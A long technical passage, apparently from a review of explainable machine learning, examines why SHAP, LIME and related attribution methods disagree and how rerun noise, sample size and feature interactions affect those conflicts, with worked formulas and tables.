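If interactions cause conflicts, one remedy is to explain the model separately in regions where it has few interactions. Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns $x_0$ when $x_1$ is zero or more, and $x_2$ otherwise. All features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. For an input with $x_0=0.8$, $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=-0.6$, the model returns 0.8, and marginal masking gives these attributions:

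| Reference data | Share of interactions | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | None | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| All inputs | Equal (SHAP) | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| All inputs | All | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Only inputs with $x_1\ge 0$ | Any | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

When all inputs are used as reference data, the three methods disagree about every feature. Within the region where $x_1$ is zero or more, the model equals $x_0$, so the methods agree exactly.

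Laberge and colleagues find such regions with a decision tree called an FD-Tree. The algorithm tries different features and thresholds for splitting a sample of instances in two. For each split, it explains the instances in each part using only that part as reference data, then measures the remaining interactions or disagreement. It keeps the split that leaves the least and repeats this within each part. In the example, it split at $x_1=0.02$, very close to the true boundary. A tree with three levels of splits has at most eight regions.

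They tested the idea on six datasets, training 60 models (random forests and boosted trees) and fitting 540 FD-Trees. The trees reduced disagreement among SHAP, methods that leave interactions out of a feature's attribution, and methods that include each interaction in full. Disagreement was measured as the squared distance between attributions, which shrinks whenever the attributions do. Attributions usually shrink within a region because its instances are more alike, and even randomly chosen regions reduced disagreement.

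To check whether smaller attributions explained the drop in disagreement, Laberge and colleagues also grew ordinary decision trees that grouped instances with similar predictions. These trees produced the smallest attributions but reduced disagreement less than FD-Trees did. Removing interactions therefore reduced disagreement by more than smaller attributions alone can explain.

Herbinger and colleagues applied GRANITE, their generalization of this approach, to the bike-rental data with three kinds of model. It can choose regions to reduce the effect of either interaction shares or masking. The table gives the range over the three models of how much disagreement remained on test data:

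| Maximum number of regions | No interactions vs. full interactions | Conditional vs. marginal masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 26–30% | 36–37% |
| 4 | 10–12% | 15–18% |
| 8 | 3–4% | 11–16% |

These reductions are large, but they come from one dataset and have no comparison with random regions, so shrinking attributions may account for part of them. If the percentages refer to squared differences, as in Laberge and colleagues' experiments, a remaining 4% means the typical difference is still 20% of its original size. Neither set of experiments includes LIME, and a drop in total distance can't be converted into a conflict rate.

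The reductions also don't show that the original conflicts were concentrated on particular instances. In the example above, the methods disagree on nearly every input before the split and on none afterwards, because the split changes the reference data for every input. The regions where disagreement persists are more informative.

Laberge and colleagues found such regions in a model that predicts whether a bank's customers will accept an offer made by phone. Among customers with a known type of phone line, SHAP agreed closely with the no-interaction method in two ranges of months but not in two others. For those two, they suggest it may be safer not to give an explanation. In a model of a robot arm with eight joints, whose angles interact strongly, eight regions were not enough to remove the disagreement. Agreement on overall feature importance improved in two of them, but the importance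 of one joint remained uncertain in others.

Regions make explanations more complex, because a user must learn where the boundaries are and read up to eight rankings instead of one. Two similar people on opposite sides of a boundary can get noticeably different explanations, even if the model's output hardly changes there, because their explanations use different reference data. The boundaries may also change with the sample used to find them. Laberge and colleagues found that the first split was very stable on two datasets but needed larger samples to become stable on the others.

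A regional explanation also covers only the differences between predictions within its region. In the bike-rental model, whether a day is a working day greatly changes the effect of the hour, so the tree splits on it. The feature is then constant within each region and gets an attribution of zero. A reader who sees only the regional attributions could conclude that working days don't matter.

Herbinger and colleagues note that regions work best when effects change abruptly. An interaction with an on/off feature can disappear after one split. If the model instead multiplies two independent features that are spread evenly over their ranges, each halving of one feature's range cuts the squared disagreement to a quarter. Two regions then leave 25% of it, four leave 6% and eight leave just under 2%. If another pair of features interacts in the same way, reaching 2% for both pairs takes 64 regions.

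### Tools for locating conflicts

Visual tools can help find conflicts without changing the explanations. *MOUNTAINEER* (Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues, 2024) sorts instances by predicted probability into overlapping ranges. Within each range, it groups instances with similar attributions, and it draws a line between two groups if they share instances. This produces one graph per explanation method.

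If one method's graph puts certain loan applicants in a single group and another's spreads them over several, the methods explain the predictions for those applicants differently. A user can select a group and see where its members appear in the other graph, which feature values distinguish them and how each method ranks their features. Solunke and colleagues used this comparison to find a set of instances in HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, where two methods disagreed substantially on feature importance.

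Comparing the shapes of the graphs doesn't reveal every conflict, so the user also has to compare the attributions. Suppose two methods give the same attributions, except that the values for loan length and debt are swapped for every applicant. The same applicants have similar attributions under both methods, so the two graphs are identical even though the methods may name different main reasons for every applicant. The graphs also depend on how many ranges the user chooses and how much those ranges overlap, so Solunke and colleagues select these settings automatically, based on how stable the resulting graph is.

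*Visagreement* (Silva, Guardieiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses agreement scores and measures of explanation quality to help users explore where methods agree or conflict, and why. The tool covers models that sort tabular data into two classes. *XALIGN* (2026) compares attributions with rule-based explanations and treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model.

### Wrong and uncertain predictions

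If methods conflicted more often on wrong predictions, a conflict could serve as a warning about the prediction. Silva and colleagues report that their tool, *Visagreement*, revealed how disagreement relates to explanation quality and to the model's accuracy. Their evidence comes from use cases, which can suggest a relationship but don't establish how strong it is on other data. The four experts who evaluated the tool assessed its effectiveness, usability and impact on decisions, so their approval isn't evidence for the relationship.

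There is no direct reason for prediction errors to cause conflicts between explanations. Local explanation methods use the model and the instance, but not the true outcome, so they would return the same explanations whether the prediction was right or wrong.

Uncertainty alone doesn't necessarily cause conflicts either. In a logistic regression that predicts a probability $p$, the gradient for feature $j$ is $w_j\,p(1-p)$, where $w_j$ is the feature's weight. Moving $p$ from 0.95 to 0.5 makes every gradient about five times as large but doesn't change their order.

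In the hepatitis study, lower overlap between explanations didn't consistently go with more errors. Logistic regression had its lowest overlap, one feature out of five, on fibrosis, yet it correctly classified all four fibrosis patients in the test set. The random forest had an overlap of four at every stage but recognized only two of the five hepatitis patients. This is weak evidence because the overlaps compare an average ranking with an explanation for one person.

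An indirect link between conflicts and errors is still plausible, because unusual instances may be harder both to predict and to explain consistently. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are unusual. For these applicants, the methods conflict 40% of the time and the model is wrong 30% of the time. For the other 800, both rates are 10%. Even if conflicts and errors are unrelated within each group, the model is wrong on 20% of the predictions where the methods conflict and 13% of the rest.

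A conflict would then be a slight warning sign of an error, but only because conflicts are more common among unusual applicants. Even so, 80% of the conflicts would be on correct predictions. To find out whether conflicts help predict errors beyond this, researchers would have to compare applicants who are equally unusual.

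## How much one method disagrees with itself

LIME and sampled versions of SHAP can produce different explanations when run twice on the same model and instance. This variation is rerun noise, and the amount of disagreement it causes on its own is the noise floor. If two SHAP runs often produce different main reasons for the same refusal, a mismatch between one SHAP run and one LIME run is weak evidence that the methods conflict.

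### Where the noise comes from

LIME generates new artificial applicants in every run, so it fits its formula to different data each time. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 LIME runs on one randomly chosen case from a breast cancer dataset, in which the five features that LIME reported varied from run to run. Part of the cause is the lasso, a type of regression that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. LIME can use it to select features, and a slightly different set of artificial cases can add or remove a feature.

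KernelSHAP can draw two things at random: the sets of features it evaluates and the training instances it uses as reference data.

Random errors partly cancel when a method averages over more draws. In the lender's linear formula, SHAP's attribution to loan length is the applicant's 48 months minus the average loan length in the reference data. Suppose loan lengths have a standard deviation of 10 months and SHAP uses 100 randomly drawn applicants as its reference. Their average, and so the attribution, is typically off by 10/√100 = 1. With 400 applicants it is off by 0.5. In general, if a single draw has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent draws has variance $\sigma^2/n$ and therefore a typical error of

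$$s=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

Halving the noise takes four times as many draws, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. For each extra draw, the method has to run the model again. According to *BayLIME* (2020), these model runs take up most of the time LIME needs, which can make large samples impractical when users expect a quick answer.

LIME and KernelSHAP fit regressions instead of taking simple averages, but regression coefficients usually follow the same rule in large samples. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved this for a modified version of KernelSHAP and expected it to hold for the original, which is harder to analyze. They also ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from census data. Nearly all the error was random variation and very little was bias, so extra samples bring the result closer to the true SHAP values. Covert and Lee reduced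 the noise further by pairing each sampled set of features with the set of all the other features.

Users can also remove the variation between runs by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that LIME's artificial data differ between runs unless the user does this. But a fixed seed only repeats the same draw, which hides the error in that draw without reducing it.

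### When noise reverses two features

Let $D$ be the gap between two features' attributions with unlimited samples. In an actual run, suppose each attribution has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The variances add, so the estimated gap has mean $D$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt2$. The run puts the features in the wrong order when the estimated gap is negative, which has probability

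$$P(\text{swap})=\Phi\left(-\frac{D}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the swap probability is $p$, two independent runs order the features differently with probability $2p(1-p)$.

| Gap $D$ | One run has the wrong order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| $s$ | 24% | 36% |
| $2s$ | 8% | 14% |
| $3s$ | 1.7% | 3.3% |
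| $4s$ | 0.2% | 0.5% |

With an error of 1 point per feature, the applicant with 30 points for loan length and 15 for debt would almost never get a different main reason. An applicant with 16 and 15 points would get the wrong main reason in 24% of runs. Four times as many samples would lower that to 8%.

The errors aren't always independent. When KernelSHAP keeps the same reference data, its attributions must add up to a fixed total, so an error that raises one feature's attribution lowers others. With only two features, the errors are exact opposites, and the estimated gap has a standard deviation of $2s$ instead of $1.41s$. Two features with a true gap of $2s$ are then ranked in the wrong order in 16% of runs, twice the figure in the table. Errors that tend to go in the same direction make swaps rarer.

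The same assumptions show how far apart two methods would be if only noise separated them. Suppose both would give a feature the same attribution with unlimited samples, and each has an independent error of $s$. Their difference is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $s\sqrt2$. The average absolute value of such a variable is its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat\phi^A-\hat\phi^B|=s\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=\frac{2s}{\sqrt\pi}\approx1.13\,s$$

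Two runs of a single method also differ by $1.13s$ on average. A user who doesn't know $s$ can therefore estimate it by running the method repeatedly and dividing the average difference between runs by 1.13.

### SHAP's top features across five runs

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP's results vary between reruns on four datasets. Two are the credit datasets German Credit and Give Me Some Credit, the second of which is used to predict serious late payment within two years. The other two cover diabetes and the incomes of people in Virginia. On each dataset they trained a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network.

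One study compared the effect of retraining a model with the effect of rerunning SHAP on an unchanged model. It used separate random seeds for training the model and drawing the reference data, and varied one while holding the other fixed. Each setting had five runs, which gave ten pairs of explanations per person. Retraining generally changed explanations more on the two small datasets, German Credit and diabetes, while rerunning SHAP had the greater effect on the two large ones.

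The table shows reruns of KernelSHAP with 100 randomly drawn reference rows. The model is an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

| Dataset | People explained | Features | Run pairs with different top threes | Run pairs with different first features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| Virginia incomes | 9,192 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
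| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On German Credit and diabetes, the first feature usually stayed the same, and most of the changes were in second or third place. But for 68% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first.

Even so, the share of Euclidean distances above the baseline from Hwang and colleagues' null model rounded to 0% on every dataset. The swap formula helps explain how both results can be true. With ten features, two runs are typically $s\sqrt{20}$ apart, where $s$ is the error in each attribution. The lowest Euclidean baseline is about 0.125 in units of predicted probability, so the runs reach it only when $s$ is about 0.028. The baseline assumes that the ten attributions add up to 0.4, or 0.04 each on average, so many of the gaps between them will be smaller than 0.028. An error just below 0.028 would put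 two features whose attributions differ by 0.028 in the wrong order in almost a quarter of runs.

More reference data reduced the instability, but slowly. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of run pairs with different top threes fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. Under the square-root rule, 16 times as many rows should cut the noise to a quarter, but the share of differing top threes fell only to about two fifths of its starting value. This is plausible if the noise at 100 rows was large enough to change many rankings, because half that noise would still change many of them.

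KernelSHAP's results vary with the choice of reference rows and the choice of feature subsets to evaluate. Using all the training data as reference data separates these two sources of noise. On the diabetes data, changes in the top three features then fell to about zero, because eight features have only 256 possible subsets and KernelSHAP evaluated them all. On German Credit, 9–13% of run pairs from the neural networks still had different top threes with most ways of choosing reference rows. KernelSHAP evaluated only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible subsets there, so the choice of subsets still varied.

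Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random rows with 100 representative points from K-means clustering. This made the runs much more alike but moved them away from the explanation based on all the training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed from that explanation in 89% of comparisons when the runs used K-means points and in 6% when they used random rows. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is close to the result a user wants to estimate.

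### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of confident predictions (probability at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with explanations of uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the confident predictions had less stable feature rankings for several models. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions for these confident predictions were small and close together, so even a little noise could reorder them.

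One German Credit applicant had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad credit risk, yet no two of the five runs gave the same top three features. The median attribution was 0.055 for savings and 0.050 for checking account status, and each had a range of about 0.04 across the runs. Five normal draws span 2.33 standard deviations on average, so the standard deviation for each feature was roughly 0.017. The swap formula then gives a 42% chance that a run puts the two features in the wrong order.

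That applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in German Credit, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

### Comparing a change with the noise floor

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows, for a single feature, that a noise floor can change the conclusion of an experiment. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and explained its predictions for 120 people. Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin before passing it to the model, and measured how much the attribution of age changed. Patel tested six versions, with three, five or ten bins of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people.

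Patel reran each method with the original ages to find the noise floor. Each figure in the table is the median change caused by binning divided by the median change between reruns, so a value above 1 means the change from binning exceeded the noise floor.

| Age bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 |
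| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

The changes in KernelSHAP were above its floor in all six conditions, and the changes in LIME were above its floor in two. Without the reruns, the LIME changes in the other four conditions would have looked like effects of binning that a user could notice. But the count for LIME depends on the scale. When Patel expressed each attribution as a share of the total, LIME was clearly above its floor only with three equal-width bins.

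Binning may have affected LIME even where the ratio is below 1. Patel used the same random draws before and after binning, which cancels much of the noise and makes small effects visible, whereas the reruns used different draws. A low ratio means that someone comparing two ordinary LIME runs couldn't distinguish the effect of binning from noise.

A change can have a ratio above 1 and still be unimportant. With ten bins of equal numbers, KernelSHAP's attribution of age moved by 0.0009, or less than a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability. This change exceeds the floor only because the floor is so low. In the median case, the top three features stayed the same in every condition under both methods.

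KernelSHAP looks far more stable in Patel's results than in Hwang and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Patel redrew the sets of features but apparently kept the same 40 reference rows, while Hwang and colleagues drew new rows for every run. A noise floor measures only the variation caused by random choices that change between reruns.

### Testing whether a ranking is stable

Rerunning a method many times is expensive, but a single run often contains enough information to estimate its own error. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use this to test whether the highest-ranked feature would still be first with unlimited samples. In the usual case, where the second-ranked feature is the most serious rival, their test at the 0.05 level requires

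$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}>1.96$$

A one-sided test of two features picked in advance would require only 1.64. The stricter threshold is necessary because the first-ranked feature may rank first only by chance. If both errors equal $s$, the gap must be at least $2.77s$. The procedure then tests the second rank against everything below it and continues down the list until a test fails. A related test checks the set of top features regardless of their order.

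Goldwasser and Hooker applied the tests to neural networks on five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 SHAP runs per input. Even on the input where they did worst, the tests verified a wrong ranking or set no more often than the chosen error rate. The tests assume independent errors, which KernelSHAP doesn't guarantee, but they stayed within the chosen error rate with KernelSHAP too.

On German Credit, the test verified a median of one rank per input at the 0.05 level. On over 25% of the inputs, it couldn't verify even the top feature. The samples for those inputs were too few to rule out another feature, though the top feature may still have been correct. A lender who gives those applicants a single main reason therefore can't be confident that a rerun would produce the same one.

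More samples can settle such cases. If single draws have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the number of draws needed for each feature is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}\right)^2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$$

With standard deviations of 10 points, a gap of 2 points takes about 190 draws per feature and a gap of 1 point takes about 770. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore propose an algorithm that concentrates its samples on features with close and relatively high ranks. Adding samples and repeating the test until it passes would produce too many false successes, so whenever a test fails, the algorithm discards the earlier draws for the two features and takes a new, larger sample.

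Verification concerns only what the method would return with unlimited samples. Running SHAP with two different sets of reference data could still give different top features, even if both are verified.

### How much noise lowers a correlation

Noise also limits how well two methods can correlate. Suppose each attribution is an underlying value plus an independent error. The correlation between two runs of method A is then the share of its variance that comes from the underlying values. Call this share $r_A$, and define $r_B$ in the same way. If the underlying values of the two methods have correlation $\rho$, the expected correlation between single runs is approximately

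$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\rho\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}$$

In Patel's experiment, the median rank correlation between reruns was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Even if the two methods had identical underlying rankings, the correlation between one run of each would be capped near

$$\sqrt{0.997\times0.944}\approx0.97$$

With Patel's 12 features, four swaps between neighbors in the ranking are enough to lower a correlation from 1 to 0.97.

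The correction is only approximate for ranks, because errors in ranks depend on the underlying ranking. An error in an attribution may leave the ranks unchanged or shift several of them, depending on the gaps between attributions. The two figures are also medians over many people, and the cap can be much lower for someone with several nearly tied features.

Still, noise of this size can't explain low correlations between methods. The correction would raise an observed correlation of 0.60 only to 0.62. On news items, Krishna and colleagues found that LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.27. If two methods had the same underlying ranking, noise alone could produce that figure only if their rerun correlations also averaged about 0.27. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples to keep their explanations nearly constant between runs, so most of that disagreement must come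 from the methods.

### Separating conflict from noise

The most direct check for a single applicant is to run both methods several times and compare how often two SHAP runs disagree, how often two LIME runs disagree, and how often a SHAP run disagrees with a LIME run. Suppose SHAP ranks loan length above debt in 90% of its runs. LIME does so in 80% of its runs in the first case below and in 20% in the second.

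| | SHAP with SHAP | LIME with LIME | SHAP with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both usually rank loan length first | 18% | 32% | 26% |
| LIME usually ranks debt first | 18% | 32% | 74% |

Each method is equally noisy in both cases. In the first, the methods share the same underlying order, and 26% of comparisons between single runs conflict only because of noise. In the second, the underlying orders themselves differ. If two methods have the same underlying order for a pair of features, they can't disagree about that order more often than the noisier method disagrees with itself. A higher rate of disagreement between the methods, estimated from enough runs, therefore points to a conflict that more samples won't remove.

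When the attributions have the same unit, a user can also estimate the size of the underlying difference. The errors add to the average squared difference between the methods, and reruns show by how much:

$$\Delta^2=\mathbb{E}(A-B)^2-\tfrac12\Big[\mathbb{E}(A-A')^2+\mathbb{E}(B-B')^2\Big]$$

$A$ and $A'$ are two runs of one method, and $B$ and $B'$ are two runs of the other. In the loan example, SHAP gives loan length 30 points and LIME gives it 24. With errors of 1 point each, the average squared difference between the methods would be 38, and the average between two runs of the same method would be 2. Subtracting 2 from 38 leaves 36, the square of the 6-point difference between SHAP and LIME.

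The reruns must use the same sample sizes as the comparison between methods, because smaller samples give noisier attributions, and noise alone lowers agreement. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels (2025)* makes this point about comparisons of explanations from different fitted models. The disagreement between SHAP runs with 1,600 reference rows would be too low a baseline for a comparison that used 100.

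A method's disagreement with itself also has to be measured on the same model and data as its disagreement with other methods. On German Credit, two runs of KernelSHAP ranked different features first in only 4.4% of comparisons, so a 40% conflict rate with another method would far exceed SHAP's own noise. On Give Me Some Credit, SHAP's first feature changed in 42.9% of comparisons, so the same conflict rate would be no higher than SHAP's disagreement with itself.

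## What grows and what shrinks as comparisons are added

Someone who compares two explanation methods on 5,000 loan applicants will find more conflicts than someone who compares them on 50. As applicants are added, the margin of error on the number of conflicts also grows, but the margin of error on the conflict rate shrinks. A difference built into the methods stays the same regardless of the number of applicants.

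### Counts, rates and the first conflict

Suppose two methods conflict on 10% of applicants, and a conflict on one applicant doesn't change the chance of a conflict on the next. According to *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), the SHAP values of independently chosen people can be treated as independent draws once the model is fixed, which supports the second assumption. Comparisons that share a person or a random draw need different formulas.

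Score each comparison 1 for a conflict and 0 otherwise. With conflict rate $p$, a single score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent scores add, so the number of conflicts $K$ in $n$ comparisons has

$$\mathbb{E}[K]=np,\qquad \text{SD}(K)=\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

Dividing the count by $n$ gives the observed conflict rate, and dividing its standard deviation by $n$ gives the standard error of that rate:

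$$\text{SE}\left(\frac{K}{n}\right)=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The methods agree on all $n$ applicants with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one conflict})=1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.1$, these formulas give:

| Comparisons | Expected conflicts | Standard deviation of the count | Standard error of the rate | Chance of at least one conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 9.5 points | 65% |
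| 50 | 5 | 2.1 | 4.2 points | 99.5% |
| 500 | 50 | 6.7 | 1.3 points | almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 21 | 0.4 points | almost 100% |

The count matters to a lender whose staff review every conflict. With 5,000 applicants, they should expect about 500 reviews and could easily get 20 more or fewer. That margin is ten times as wide as with 50 applicants, but it is 4% of the expected count, compared with 42% for 50 applicants.

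The disagreement rate matters to someone who wants to know how often the methods conflict in general. Quadrupling the number of applicants halves its standard error.

The chance of at least one conflict is a poor measure of how well the methods agree, because it grows with the number of comparisons. Even with a conflict rate of 1%, the chance is 39% for 50 applicants and 99% for 500. Finding a conflict somewhere in a large dataset is therefore almost no evidence of a problem. Finding none is more informative. If the true rate were 5.8%, 50 comparisons would all agree only one time in 20, so 50 agreements suggest a rate below about 6%.

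The numbers in the table are calculated from an assumed 10% rate, but the same formulas apply to measured rates. Pandey and colleagues reported 43 conflicts in 500 cases, which is a rate of 8.6% with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points if the cases were independent. The standard error reflects only the variation from sampling cases. LIME and SHAP may also have explained two different models, and sampling 50,000 cases wouldn't rule that out.

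### Sums and averages of attribution differences

A conflict rate ignores how far apart the attributions are. To measure that, let $d_i$ be method A's attribution minus method B's for one feature and applicant $i$. Suppose these differences have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ across applicants. For independent applicants, the sum and the average of the signed differences are

$$\sum_i d_i = n\mu \pm \tau\sqrt n,\qquad \frac1n\sum_i d_i=\mu\pm\frac{\tau}{\sqrt n}$$

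where the number after ± is one standard deviation. The absolute differences $|d_i|$ can't cancel, so their sum grows in proportion to $n$ and their average settles at a fixed positive value.

For example, suppose method A gives debt 2 points more than method B on average, and the differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points:

| Applicants | Sum of signed differences | Average signed difference | Sum of absolute differences | Average absolute difference |
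|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 ± 71 | 2 ± 1.4 | 407 | 8.1 ± 0.9 |
| 500 | 1,000 ± 224 | 2 ± 0.4 | 4,070 | 8.1 ± 0.3 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 ± 707 | 2 ± 0.1 | 40,700 | 8.1 ± 0.1 |

The 2-point systematic difference is hard to tell from zero with 50 applicants but clear with 5,000, because averaging over more applicants cancels most of the variation around it. The absolute difference for a typical applicant is still 8 points, so someone who reports only the signed average could conclude that the methods nearly agree, even though they give most applicants quite different attributions.

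A sum of absolute differences is also a poor summary because it grows with the number of applicants. The sum is 100 times as large for 5,000 applicants as for 50, even when the methods agree equally well in both cases. A larger study will therefore appear to show more disagreement unless the sum is divided by the number of applicants.

In the lender's formula, some systematic differences are the same for every applicant. Near-passing applicants' loans are on average 22 months longer than those of all applicants, so using these applicants as SHAP's reference data lowers every attribution to loan length by 22 points. The average difference is therefore 22 points whether the comparison covers one applicant or a million.

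Signed SHAP values can also cancel out when averaged. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value for an applicant is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. If the reference data are all applicants, these differences average to zero over all applicants, and so do the SHAP values, however strongly the model relies on the feature. This is why global importance scores usually average absolute values. The cancellation also matters in the language-model experiment below.

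### Two methods, one global ranking

Global rankings can agree even when two methods conflict on every applicant. In the earlier example of two applicants, SHAP and LIME gave different main reasons for each applicant but had identical averages. In a dataset made of 2,500 copies of that pair, the methods would conflict on all 5,000 applicants, but their global rankings would still be identical.

The same can happen with signs. In the model $3X_1X_2+X_3+2X_4$, the attribution to $X_1$ without interactions is $3x_1$ if the reference has $X_1=0$ and $X_2=1$, and $-3x_1$ if it has $X_1=0$ and $X_2=-1$. These attributions have opposite signs whenever $x_1$ isn't zero, but their absolute values are equal, so both references give the same global ranking if they are otherwise the same.

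Those two cases were built to make the point, but a milder version occurs in any linear model. *CIMLA* (2023), which uses SHAP to infer how causal networks differ, shows that the root-mean-square of a feature's SHAP values equals the size of its weight, $|w_j|$, if the features are independent and have variance 1. The plain gradient returns $w_j$ for every instance, so the two methods have the same global ranking. Now suppose there are two normally distributed features with weights 3 and 2. The gradient always ranks the first feature higher. SHAP ranks the second one higher whenever $|2x_2|>|3x_1|$, which has probability

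$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{2}{3}\approx 0.37$$

As instances are added, the two global rankings become increasingly certain to match, while the share of instances where the two methods give different main features settles at 37%.

A reader may also infer from a global ranking whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, which the ranking doesn't show. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four strongest factors for one loan applicant, with their signs, and the five most important features overall. The model described three of the four factors as raising the applicant's risk, although the attributions had them lowering it. Pratama and Tseng connect this failure to features whose sign varies between applicants, such as income. Income's more common sign had a 53% share, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, so it can't be distinguished from an even split. But the prompt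 included the signs for this applicant, so variation between applicants can't fully explain the failure. The evidence also comes from a single audited case.

### How quickly a global ranking settles

More instances do make one method's global ranking more reliable. Let $G$ be the true gap between two features' average absolute attributions, and let $\omega$ be the standard deviation, across instances, of the difference between their absolute attributions. For large samples, the chance that $n$ instances put the features in the wrong order is about

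$$P(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\left(-\frac{G\sqrt n}{\omega}\right)$$

The model above shows how slow this can be for near-ties. Under marginal masking, the average absolute attributions are:

| Share of the interaction | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Equal (SHAP) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1 | 2.33 |
| All | 2.39 | 2.39 | 1 | 2.33 |

With full interactions, $X_1$ is ahead of $X_4$ by only 0.06, and $\omega$ is 2.41. The chance of ranking them in the wrong order is 43% with 50 instances, 29% with 500 and 4% with 5,000.

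That uncertainty disappears with enough instances, but the rows still differ. SHAP ranks $X_4$ first at any sample size, while the method that includes interactions in full eventually ranks $X_1$ and $X_2$ above $X_4$. Herbinger and colleagues, whose model this is, make the general point that interactions and dependence between features cause methods to disagree about global importance too.

A ranking may settle quickly if its features are well separated. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compared global SHAP rankings based on 50, 100 and 300 instances with rankings based on up to 600, and found that they were already stable at the small sample sizes. On a bike-rental dataset, however, the ranking was stable but the simplified explanation built from it was less faithful and more ambiguous than on several other datasets. Repeating a ranking on a new sample therefore checks only for sampling variation.

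### Errors that more instances leave in place

Scientists in fields from medicine to physics average absolute SHAP values over many instances and treat features with small averages as unimportant. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that a model can depend on a feature even when that feature's average is exactly zero. In their example, the data form a ring and the model's output depends on both features, yet one of them has a SHAP value of zero everywhere on the ring.

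A smaller invented case shows the mechanism. Suppose the data contain only four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$, all equally common:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Occurs in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 or −1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 or −1 | −3 | no |
| −1 | 1 or −1 | 3 | no |

When $x_2$ is 0, the output depends entirely on $x_1$. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, the output is 1. If $x_1$ becomes known first, interventional SHAP fills in $x_2$ from the data, where it is 0 half the time. The average output is then ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1, which is 1 below the overall average of 0. If $x_1$ becomes known second, the output rises from 0 to 1. These changes of −1 and 1 average to zero, so SHAP gives $x_1$ no credit and attributes the whole output to $x_2$. At $x_1=-1$, the signs are reversed and $x_1$ again gets zero, as it does at the other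 two points.

Explaining 5,000 such instances would give $x_1$ an average importance of exactly zero, with no sampling error. The average is zero because the model's behavior on combinations that never occur, such as $x_1=1$ with $x_2=1$, cancels the effect that $x_1$ has on real instances.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling each column of the dataset separately before computing SHAP values. This creates the missing combinations, and at $x_1=x_2=1$ the SHAP value of $x_1$ is −2. They prove that a user can safely discard a feature if its average over the shuffled data is small. Their counterexamples are specially designed functions, so they show that the usual practice has no guarantee, but not how often it misleads people with ordinary trained models.

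Explaining more instances also doesn't reduce errors in the model itself. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) considers users who want to know how important a feature is in the world, for whom the trained model is only an estimate. Under its assumptions about how slowly models improve with more data, the model's own error is the main source of inaccurate importance scores. In the paper, combining several models into one and explaining the result worked better than explaining each model and averaging the scores, although the size of the gain depended heavily on the importance measure.

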